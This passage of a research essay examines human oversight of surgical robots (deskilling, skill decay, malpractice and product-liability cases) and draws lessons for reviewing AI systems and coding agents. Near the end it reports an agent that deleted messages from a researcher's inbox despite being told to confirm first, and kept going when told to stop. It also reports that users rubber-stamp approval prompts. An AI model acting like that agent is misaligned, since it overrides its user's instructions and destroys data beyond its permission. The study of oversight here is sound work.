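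Senior surgeons have understandable reasons for keeping the controls. Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable* describes an expert removing lymph nodes in ten minutes and a trainee struggling for forty minutes to do the same. Trainees also learn less from watching the expert than they do in open surgery. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains that they see the instruments move but not the surgeon's hands or feet. They can't tell when the surgeon disconnects the controls to reposition the hands or presses a pedal to switch robotic arms.

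The trainees who succeeded broke their profession's norms in three ways. They specialised in robotic surgery early, some in medical school, according to The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*. They practised on simulators and watched recorded operations on YouTube. They also operated close to the limit of their ability with little expert supervision. Hospitals did not forbid or punish any of this.

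Beane studied how people learn to use the robot and did not test anyone's open surgery. The findings are still relevant because trainees who specialised early got less general training, which surgeons rely on in a conversion. The trainees who became best at using the robot may therefore be among the least prepared to operate without it. This is an inference, and the fieldwork is about a decade old. More recently, *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reported that trainees in structured programmes can take part in robotic gallbladder removal without raising complication rates. But hospitals still vary a great deal in how much trainees do themselves and whether they have a second console.

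### Fewer open operations to learn on

*Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* examined the 2018 to 2024 logs of operations that American trainees took part in. The number of hysterectomies per trainee was stable, but trainees did more of them laparoscopically and fewer through an open cut in the abdomen or through the vagina. They also did far fewer operations for invasive cancer. The robot is only one possible cause of these changes. The paper also mentions growing numbers of trainees, better treatment without surgery, and specialists taking over cases. The shift from abdominal to laparoscopic hysterectomy had also begun before 2018.

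Qualified surgeons are doing less open surgery as well. *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients* followed four types of operation, including hernia repair and bowel removal, from 2010 to 2018. Among Medicare patients, the robotic share rose from 0.5% to 11.9% and the open share fell by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Among privately insured patients, the open share fell by about 2.4 points a year. For bowel removal and repair of hernias in the front of the abdomen, laparoscopic surgery also declined as robots spread. Surgeons were therefore probably getting less practice at both methods they would need if a robot failed.

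These figures measure opportunities to practise, not skill. A trainee who has done 40 open operations instead of 60 may still be competent, and case logs don't show how well anyone would cope with an unplanned open operation.

### How quickly unused skills fade

The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes two studies in which people practised an exercise on a robotic simulator until they were proficient, then stopped for 6 weeks in one study and 12 in the other. In both, they were slower and less accurate when they returned, and made more errors. This matters for a surgeon returning to the robot after leave. The skills needed in a conversion may last somewhat longer, since laparoscopic skills decline six to eight months after training, according to the systematic review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*.

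*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* tested beginners who had learned to operate under a microscope and then had a year off. They kept about 76% of the speed they had gained, 68% of the reduction in errors and 60% of the improvement in quality. On an immediate second try, they regained most of the lost speed, but they still made more errors and did lower-quality work than at the end of training. A surgeon converting in an emergency gets no practice attempt, so the first-try scores are the relevant ones.

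Most research on skill decay involves beginners, and its results vary widely. The Australian review cites orthopaedic trainees who completely lost a simulated shoulder skill within six months, and anaesthetists who kept 80% of their emergency airway skills. A surgeon who has done 3,000 open operations would probably forget much more slowly than someone who learned on a short course.

A rough calculation shows how rarely the robot itself gives surgeons a reason to practise. If they convert about 1% of robotic operations, then:

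average years between conversions = 100 ÷ robotic operations per year

At a conversion rate of about 1%, a surgeon who does 200 robotic operations a year would convert about once every six months, and one who does 50 would convert once every two years. Laparoscopic skills decline after six to eight months without practice, and the less busy surgeon will go much longer than that unless they also do planned open or laparoscopic operations. More reliable robots lengthen the gap by making conversions rarer.

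### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most widely discussed recent evidence of deskilling in medicine concerns AI-assisted colonoscopy, which involves no surgical robot. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

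Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

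Several other explanations are possible. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

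The drop also varied widely between centres and between endoscopists. It was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. On these figures, the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, although they did only about a quarter of the later examinations without AI.

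The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same centres achieved before they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If the endoscopists had simply come to depend on the software, they would probably have done at least as well with it on as they did before. A change in the patients or the workload would have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

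Even if the effect is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that endoscopists who expect help in spotting growths may turn to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. A missed growth is just as bad for the patient either way, but the remedy differs. An endoscopist who has changed habits may need only a reminder that the AI is off, whereas one who has lost the skill needs practice. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating".

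Other studies have mostly not found the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
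|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. But by then the less experienced endoscopists had also had well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden some deskilling. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with a change ranging from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists had also gained nothing from using the AI, and may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days.

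Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years, in a study discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The endoscopists' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and patients examined without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%), so the two groups may not have been comparable. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team accepted that studies of deskilling have differed too much to allow definite conclusions. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later got better results, but it compared only six people.

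Much larger studies can leave the question open if they never switch the AI off. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that installed AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the AI was taken away. Good results with a surgical robot could similarly hide a surgeon's lack of skill at open surgery.

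The Polish endoscopists are otherwise only loosely comparable to surgeons who use robots. The endoscopists still practised the skill in question on days without AI, whereas a surgeon at a console gets no practice at opening an abdomen, so the risk of losing the skill is greater for surgeons. On the other hand, a da Vinci does not detect anything on the surgeon's behalf, so surgeons have less reason to stop looking carefully themselves.

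### Why the fallback may hold up

Robots could also improve training. With two consoles, an expert can hand over part of an operation and take it back within seconds. Simulators let trainees repeat a difficult step as often as they like. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) describes a virtual-reality headset system that lets trainees practise realistic procedures anywhere. It also describes Beane's project to build a shared library of annotated surgical videos. Similar tools could help teach emergency conversion, but trainees would also need physical practice to learn to control real bleeding by hand.

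Some of what surgeons learn on a robot should carry over to other methods, because the anatomy, the order of the steps and the signs of trouble are largely the same whichever instruments they use. A surgeon who trained mostly on robots would know which artery was bleeding and what to do about it, but might be slow to reach it.

In *Operating in the shadows*, a 2017 doctoral thesis, Beane studied surgical teams that usually had well-maintained robots but sometimes had to use an unreliable one. Their patients did just as well with the unreliable robot, because the staff did a lot of extra work to make up for its faults. This is among the better evidence that people can protect patients from a failing robot. But keeping a poor robot going is different from operating without one, and surgeons then were more likely than surgeons now to have trained in open surgery.

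Hospitals might not need every robotic surgeon to be good at open surgery if a specialist were always available. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 robotic operations a year and converts 1% of them to open surgery. Ten surgeons handling their own conversions would each do about one a year, while two specialists handling them all would each do about five, in addition to their usual open operations. This would keep the specialists in practice, but the hospital would need one of them nearby whenever it used the robot.

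Backup works well when the patient can safely wait ten minutes, but if an artery tears, the surgeon already in the room has to act. Even then, the console surgeon may need only to open the abdomen, press on or pack the bleeding area, and wait for the specialist. Those steps are much easier to learn and maintain than a complete open operation, and every robotic surgeon could reasonably be expected to rehearse them.

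### Testing the fallback

Researchers have measured how much trainees practise, how quickly simulator skills fade and how often endoscopists find polyps. These measurements are only indirect evidence that surgeons are becoming worse at rescuing patients when a robot fails. Comparing conversions to open surgery by surgeons trained mainly on robots with those by surgeons trained in open surgery would be a more direct test, but a fair comparison would be hard because real conversions vary so much in urgency and difficulty.

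A simulation would be a fairer test. Researchers could give each surgeon an apparently routine robotic operation on a realistic model, then make the robot fail while a vessel was bleeding. They would measure how long the surgeon took to control the bleeding and how much fluid the model lost. Assessors who did not know the surgeon's background would grade the technique.

To tell the three problems apart, researchers would need to know how many open operations each surgeon had done in total and in the past year. Poor results among surgeons with many open operations in their careers but few recent ones would suggest deskilling or short-term decay. A second attempt after a brief refresher would help separate the two, because a surgeon who recovered quickly had probably not lost the skill for good. If surgeons with little open experience did badly on both attempts, they had probably never acquired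 the skill. To reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 75%, the study would need about 100 surgeons in each group.

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track endoscopists' results with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. Hospitals could start doing the equivalent for robotic surgery now, by recording how many open operations each surgeon does in a year and arranging practice for anyone who has gone six months without one.

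## Whom the courts hold responsible

A patient who wants compensation for an injury has to decide whom to sue and what to accuse them of. Most claims over robotic surgery are of four kinds.

| Claim | What the patient has to show | Usual defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The surgeon or staff fell below the standard of competent care, and this caused the injury | Surgeon, hospital |
| Product liability | The robot had a defect when it left the maker, and the defect caused the injury | Maker |
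| Failure to warn, a form of product liability | The maker gave inadequate warnings about the robot's dangers, and this caused the injury | Maker |
| Lack of informed consent | Nobody explained a risk or an alternative that the patient needed to know about before agreeing | Surgeon, hospital |

In a malpractice case, a surgeon who did what a competent colleague would have done should win, however badly the operation ended. Product claims often fall under strict liability, so the maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care.

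In theory, these rules protect surgeons from blame for failures they could not have caught. For example, missing a crack in an instrument's insulation is not malpractice if no competent surgeon would have noticed it. But the rules also make legal responsibility a poor measure of control. A maker can be liable for a fault that nobody at the company could have stopped during the operation, and a surgeon who could easily have prevented an injury may win the case because the patient can't prove what caused it.

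Hospitals can be liable for their own mistakes, such as letting an untrained surgeon use the robot, and sometimes for other people's. In *Ethical and legal aspects concerning robotic surgery in Brazil*, Trindade, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) explain that Brazilian surgeons are liable only if they were at fault, while manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. A hospital may share either liability, so it might have to pay for a software fault that none of its staff could have detected. The paper also describes "ghost" surgeons, proctors who take over most of an operation, often without the patient's knowledge, which makes it hard to establish who was in charge.

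### Sixty-one American lawsuits

For *Medical malpractice in robotic surgery* (2022), De Ravin, Sell and colleagues searched the legal database Westlaw for American malpractice suits that concerned robotic operations and ended between January 2006 and August 2021. They found 61 suits in 25 states. A suit could include several allegations.

| | 2006–2013 (16 suits) | 2014–2021 (45 suits) |
|---|---|---|
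| Verdict for the defendant | 11 (69%) | 35 (78%) |
| Verdict for the patient | 5 (31%) | 4 (9%) |
| Settlement | 0 | 6 (13%) |
| Alleged negligent surgery | 12 (75%) | 37 (82%) |
| Alleged wrong or missed diagnosis | 4 (25%) | 21 (47%) |
| Alleged lack of informed consent | 3 (19%) | 14 (31%) |
| Alleged failure to calibrate or operate the robot | 0 | 5 (11%) |
| Alleged poor training | 4 (25%) | 2 (4%) |
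| Alleged manufacturing problem | 2 (13%) | 1 (2%) |

The percentages people usually quote from this study describe only the 45 later suits. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* attributes 169 allegations to all 61 suits, but these come from the later suits alone, and the 16 earlier suits contained another 59. Defendants won 46 of the 61 suits (75%) over the whole period. In the later suits, excluding settlements, they won 35 of 39 verdicts (90%).

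Both papers report that suits rose by more than 250%, but an increase from 16 to 45 is 181%. Surgeons were also doing far more robotic operations by then, so the increase doesn't show that an operation had become more likely to lead to a lawsuit. De Ravin and colleagues report 13 payments in the later period, averaging about $1.25 million, but four verdicts for patients and six settlements make only ten, so the average is uncertain.

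Patients alleged a manufacturing problem in only three of the 61 suits, or four according to the paper's text. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* concludes that the legal risk comes mainly from human error rather than the device. The suits are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. De Ravin and colleagues searched for malpractice cases, and a patient who thought the robot was defective would have good reason to bring a product claim against the maker instead. Lawyers can also allege only problems that somebody has noticed. A diagnosis missed a week after surgery leaves evidence in the medical notes, but a cracked instrument may already have been reused or thrown away.

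Another count had a similar result and has similar limits. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* describes an analysis of 123 claims from 2000 to 2017, taken from the Bloomberg Law database. Only two of the claims cited device failure. The medical news site MDedge notes that a study of robotic litigation based on Bloomberg's database left out class actions and settled cases, while one based on Westlaw relied on reports of jury verdicts.

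Very few injuries lead to a verdict. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 1,535 reports of injury or death in MAUDE from 2000 to 2013, and De Ravin and colleagues found 16 malpractice suits that ended between 2006 and 2013, or roughly one suit for every hundred reports. Many of the injured patients had no good claim, since surgery can go wrong without anyone being at fault, but others will have settled early, given up, or never found a lawyer. The remaining suits are a poor sample of operations in which a robot failed, because they include only cases where the patient had enough evidence to continue and the two sides could not agree on a settlement.

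### A robot that stopped mid-operation

Individual judgments cover few patients, but they can describe what happened in much more detail. In June 2005, Roland Mracek had his prostate removed at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania. During the operation, the da Vinci robot began to display error messages. The team restarted it and made some progress before the errors returned. They undocked the robot, restarted it again, and phoned the maker's technical support. A company representative came into the operating room to help.

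One arm seemed to be at fault, so the team moved another into its place, but that arm worked for a while and then failed too. The surgeon then tried to operate laparoscopically while the robot held the camera, but the team could not move the camera arm even by hand. The surgeon gave up on the robot at about 10:45, and the laparoscopic equipment was ready at about 11:30. A week later, Mracek went back to hospital with heavy bleeding. He also developed erectile dysfunction and lasting pain, and he blamed the malfunction and the delay.

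The surgeon did much of what meaningful oversight requires. The robot signalled the fault, so the surgeon didn't need to be vigilant to notice it, but the surgeon did recognise that the repairs weren't working and finished the operation another way. The changeover took 45 minutes, while trained teams in simulated emergencies need only a minute or two to reach the patient. Those teams were responding to bleeding or a stopped heart, though, and the court mentions neither in its account of Mracek's operation.

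Mracek sued the hospital and Intuitive, and the hospital left the case early. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled for Intuitive without a trial. The judge thought jurors could not tell from error messages alone whether such a complex machine was defective, and Mracek had no expert report on the robot. He also had no evidence that the malfunction caused his injuries. Erectile dysfunction is a known risk of prostate removal, and his own urologist had called the operation "very successful".

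Pennsylvania law allows a patient to infer a defect from a malfunction, but only after ruling out other reasonable causes. Intuitive, the robot's maker, argued that there were many such causes because the procedure required "a multitude of medical decisions and judgments made by the surgeon". The judge agreed. Intuitive's defence therefore relied partly on the surgeon's control over the operation, although nobody had shown that any decision by the surgeon had caused the error messages.

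The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against the patient in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), chiefly for lack of evidence that the robot's malfunction had caused the injury. Neither the appeals court nor the lower court found the surgeon at fault. The patient received nothing from the robot's maker, even though the whole team and a company representative had seen the robot fail.

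### Who has to receive the warning

In September 2008, a surgeon in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. The surgeon had done 80 to 100 open prostate removals and two robotic ones with a proctor, and this was the first robotic one without a proctor. Intuitive advised new users to choose simple cases and to avoid patients who were obese or had previously had lower abdominal surgery. It also warned surgeons to tilt the patient steeply, head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39, above Intuitive's limit of 30, and had had three lower abdominal operations. Because of his weight, the surgeon did not tilt him steeply.

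During the operation, the surgeon found a tear in Taylor's rectum and switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor's lungs and kidneys failed for a time, and he could no longer walk without help. He died about four years later.

The surgeon, a partner, their practice and the hospital all settled before trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The trial judge dismissed every claim against it except failure to warn. Intuitive's expert testified that the surgeon had been negligent, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

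In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker that properly warns the doctor does not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor can explain the risks. Intuitive argued that warning the surgeon was enough for the hospital too. The majority disagreed, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed the warnings to set sensible rules. The judges compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

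The court ordered a new trial and said strict liability should apply to the warnings. It also said the trial judge was right to let jurors consider whether the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause, one that breaks the link between the maker's conduct and the injury. A dissenting judge accepted that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but thought only the hospital could sue over a failure to do so.

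The court recognised a form of control that hospitals exercise before surgery begins. This hospital let surgeons work alone after two proctored operations, while two others in the state required three and four. A stricter rule might have kept this surgeon from operating on Taylor alone, without anyone having to spot a problem during the operation. But the court did not describe any malfunction of the robot, so the case doesn't show whether the surgeon could have caught one.

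### Consent to a new machine

Germany's highest civil court considered a case involving a robot that carries out a plan by itself. In 1995, a woman had a hip replacement in which the robot, ROBODOC, milled the cavity for the implant. The operation took five and a half hours and the implant fitted exactly, but she suffered nerve damage that impaired her leg and foot. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon.

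In *VI ZR 323/04* (2006), the Bundesgerichtshof accepted the lower court's findings that the doctors were entitled to offer the ROBODOC robot and that the surgeon had made no mistake. An expert witness said that fitting a new hip socket in such a tight space can overstretch the nerve, and that surgeons can't always avoid this. ROBODOC mills the thigh bone, so on this account the nerve injury probably came from a part of the operation that people did by hand.

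The court did find a flaw in the consent. The doctors had told the woman that the method was new and had explained its known advantages and drawbacks compared with manual surgery, but they should also have told her explicitly that it might carry unknown risks. Doctors don't have to give this warning for standard treatments, but ROBODOC was first tried on patients in 1992, and the clinic had used it only since 1994.

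She lost anyway because the doctors had told her about the risk of nerve damage, even though they had explained it in connection with the conventional operation. On this reasoning, a patient who had heard nothing about unknown risks would have a stronger claim if the robot injured them in a way nobody had mentioned. Consent rules affect who bears the loss and let patients refuse, but they don't help the surgeon detect that the cutter is in the wrong place.

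### Suits that ended without a judgment

Some of the suits most relevant to machine failure never produced a ruling on what the machine did. Law360's *Sultzer v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2024) reports that a widower sued Intuitive in a Florida federal court in February 2024. He alleged that the company had hidden a defect in the da Vinci that allowed electricity to arc during his wife's operation, burning her small intestine and leading to her death. He agreed to drop the suit that July. Justia's page for *Franklin et al v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc. et al* lists two case numbers for him, both opened on the same day, and the reported withdrawal concerns the second.

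If the allegation was true, the surgeon may have had no realistic chance to prevent the burn. But the withdrawal of the suit doesn't show whether there was a defect, because people drop suits for many reasons, including a private settlement, weak evidence and procedural problems.

Intuitive has also settled at least one case during a trial. According to LexisNexis' *Zarick v. Intuitive Surgical Inc., et al* (2016), a woman sought $30 million, claiming that a defective robot had severely injured her during a hysterectomy. The trial began on 7 April 2016, and the company settled under confidential terms on 20 April. The proceedings were recorded in full, so some of the evidence is available, but no jury decided whether the robot was defective.

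*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* lists two more settlements over alleged malfunctions. One, for $700,000, followed a gallbladder removal in which a robotic arm allegedly moved by itself and cut the patient's liver. The other, for an undisclosed sum, followed a bowel operation in which the patient died after alleged electrical arcing. The review does not identify who paid. The gallbladder claim was for improper use as well as malfunction, so the patient's lawyers may have blamed both the surgeon and the machine.

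A public finding would be most useful in suits over sudden movement and stray current, because it could establish what the surgeon saw and how long there was to react. A settlement can be a good result for the patient and still leave these questions unanswered. Parties settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, so a payment does not prove that either the machine or the surgeon failed.

### Whom the public blames

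Jurors are members of the public, so public opinion gives some idea of how they might assign blame. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) reports a survey of 2,191 people in 78 countries, who read about five imaginary operations and chose the party most responsible for the harm.

| What happened | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely cuts a major blood vessel | That surgeon, 67.6% |
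| A robotic telescope malfunctions and misleads the surgeon about where a vessel is | Maker, 69.6% |
| A supervised robot puts a spinal screw in the wrong place, although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Maker, 63.4% |
| A supervised robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
| A robot that makes all the decisions cannot manage a complication | Maker, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

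The survey paper interprets the last two answers as support for the moral crumple zone, because many people blamed a surgeon who had little or no part in the decisions. The last case fits that interpretation fairly well, since the surgeon only referred the patient for the operation. The hip replacement fits it less well, because the surgeon had recommended the operation and the robot had carried it out successfully. Respondents may therefore have blamed the surgeon for a bad recommendation.

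The spinal case is the best test of oversight because the surgeon was watching while the robot went wrong. Most people blamed the maker, but about 24% blamed the surgeon, going by the published totals. The description omits whether the surgeon could have seen that the screw was off course. Some of that 24% may have assumed that anyone supervising a robot should be able to stop it, an assumption that registration errors call into question.

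Respondents also had an easier task than a jury. They knew from the survey that the telescope had malfunctioned and that the surgeon's programming was correct, whereas Mracek lost partly because he could not prove a defect. Respondents also had to choose a single party, but jurors can divide the blame. In one case listed in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a patient died after staff missed a bowel leak, and the $1.2 million verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

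The sample was not representative either. The researchers recruited some people through their own social networks and paid others a dollar each to respond online. Healthcare workers were slightly more likely to blame the surgeon and slightly less likely to blame the maker.

### Do surgeons take the blame for the machine?

A clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone would need a machine that failed, a surgeon who could not have prevented the harm, and a court or a public that blamed the surgeon anyway. None of the cases above clearly has all three. Taylor's surgeon ignored specific warnings, and nobody established that the robot had malfunctioned. Mracek's robot did malfunction, but no court blamed his surgeon. The German patient's surgeon was cleared of any mistake.

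The broader pattern also suggests that surgeons do not routinely take the blame for known malfunctions. Defendants won most of the malpractice suits. Patients who suspected the robot was at fault sued its maker, which settled at least one case. Most people in the survey also blamed the maker when they knew the equipment had failed. However, the defence verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the suits did not allege a malfunction. A suit can also take years and damage a surgeon's reputation even if the surgeon wins.

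A milder version of Elish's claim has more support. Makers do benefit from the surgeon's formal authority. Intuitive pointed to the surgeon's decisions in Mracek's case and to the surgeon's negligence in Taylor's. Blaming the surgeon was reasonable in Taylor's case, because the surgeon knew the risks and could have chosen another patient, but much less convincing in Mracek's, because the surgeon's many decisions did not explain why the robot stopped working. Confidential settlements can also protect a maker's reputation even when it pays, which matters because Elish's theory concerns public blame as well as money.

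The cases that would best support the theory may be impossible to recognise. Suppose cracked insulation on an instrument burns 100 patients, and nobody notices until their bowels leak days later. If hospitals find and test the instrument in only 10 of these cases, the other 90 patients will have little evidence of a defect. Those who sue will probably allege negligent surgery or a late diagnosis. Some surgeons might lose, and the verdicts would look like ordinary malpractice. The 37 later suits that alleged negligent surgery could include several such cases or none.

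Hospitals could make such cases easier to detect by keeping every instrument from an operation until the patient had recovered, or at least by tracking which instruments the team had used so that staff could test them after an unexplained injury. They could also save the robot's log and the video from the endoscope. This evidence would help patients with a valid claim against the maker and protect surgeons from blame for faults they could not have seen. It might sometimes count against surgeons instead, by showing that a warning was on the screen for several minutes before anyone acted.

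## What this implies for AI systems with a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must direct or approve what a system does. Surgery is useful for judging this safeguard because it has relied on one for decades. The argument from surgery to AI has three premises:

1. Surgeons have better conditions for oversight than most people who review the work of AI systems.
2. Surgeons still miss some kinds of machine failure.
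3. People catch fewer failures when conditions are worse.

If all three are true, people who review AI work will miss failures too, and probably more of them.

Surgeons miss some failures, such as cracked insulation outside the camera's view or a marker that slips after registration. But nobody has measured how often surgeons catch failures overall, so we can't use surgery to estimate what share of AI failures a reviewer will miss. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers work under worse conditions than surgeons, or that the difference affects how many failures reviewers catch.

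### How reviewers' conditions compare with surgeons'

A surgeon at a da Vinci console steers continuously, has trained for years, operates on one patient at a time, and may face a lawsuit if the operation goes badly. Someone who reviews AI output often sees only the finished work and has many items to check. Some reviewers could not have done the work themselves, which may be why they used AI.

The contrast is greatest with agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents ask for permission before a step that could do damage. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove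 that users are careless. But in interviews with software workers for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one person reported paying less attention as the requests became familiar, and another reported often approving them without much thought when rushing.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

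Besides reviewing finished work, the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and watched it in progress. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Some rejections are surely matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with a plan than with a single action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

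Most reviewers of AI work are therefore more like a surgeon who approves a plan and watches a robot mill bone than one who operates from a da Vinci console. The watching surgeon's main difficulty is that a display using the same faulty map as the drill won't reveal the error. Reviewers have the same difficulty when they check an AI system's answer against its own explanation, which may repeat the answer's mistake.

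### What makes AI work easier to check

In other ways, a reviewer of text or code is much better off than a surgeon, who works on tissue that bleeds and moves and cannot test a cut beforehand or undo it afterwards. The reviewer can read the text twice, leave it until the next day, or give it to a colleague. A programmer can run the code on a copy of the data, try it again with different inputs, and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

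These are strong reasons to expect better oversight of AI than of surgical robots, as long as the work stays on a screen until somebody approves it. They no longer apply once an agent can send messages, spend money or delete files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

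Approval can also come too late to matter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed the action. It suggests tracing a proposed action all the way through the software to check that a rejection blocks every route and that any change to the action requires new approval.

Having time to check also helps only if people use it well. Several recent experiments have tested whether they do.

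### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

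In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%), but whether they did so depended heavily on the citations.

- When they thought no source supported the AI system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions (92%).
- When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in 8 of 23 (35%).

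The physicians judged the sources themselves, so this comparison was not randomised. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have read the sources more generously. But the result fits an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. In that study, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

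The AI system still helped the physicians overall, leading them to correct 110 wrong answers and change 23 right ones to wrong ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which AI assistance also improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse. As with surgical robots, however, better average results don't show that people catch the machine's errors.

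### Programmers who receive faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests did not detect in the other two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

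Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In one task, the faulty program ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

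| Stage | Number reaching it |
|---|---|
| Silent defects | 71 |
| Participant checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The biggest drop came between the second and third stages, where people were checking the code but looking at the wrong things. Once the evidence was in front of them, they recognised the defect 86% of the time. Noticing was the hardest step, as it is for surgeons with silent failures. A manager who counted only how often people ran a test would have thought nearly all of them were overseeing the agent.

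### People who approve an agent's actions

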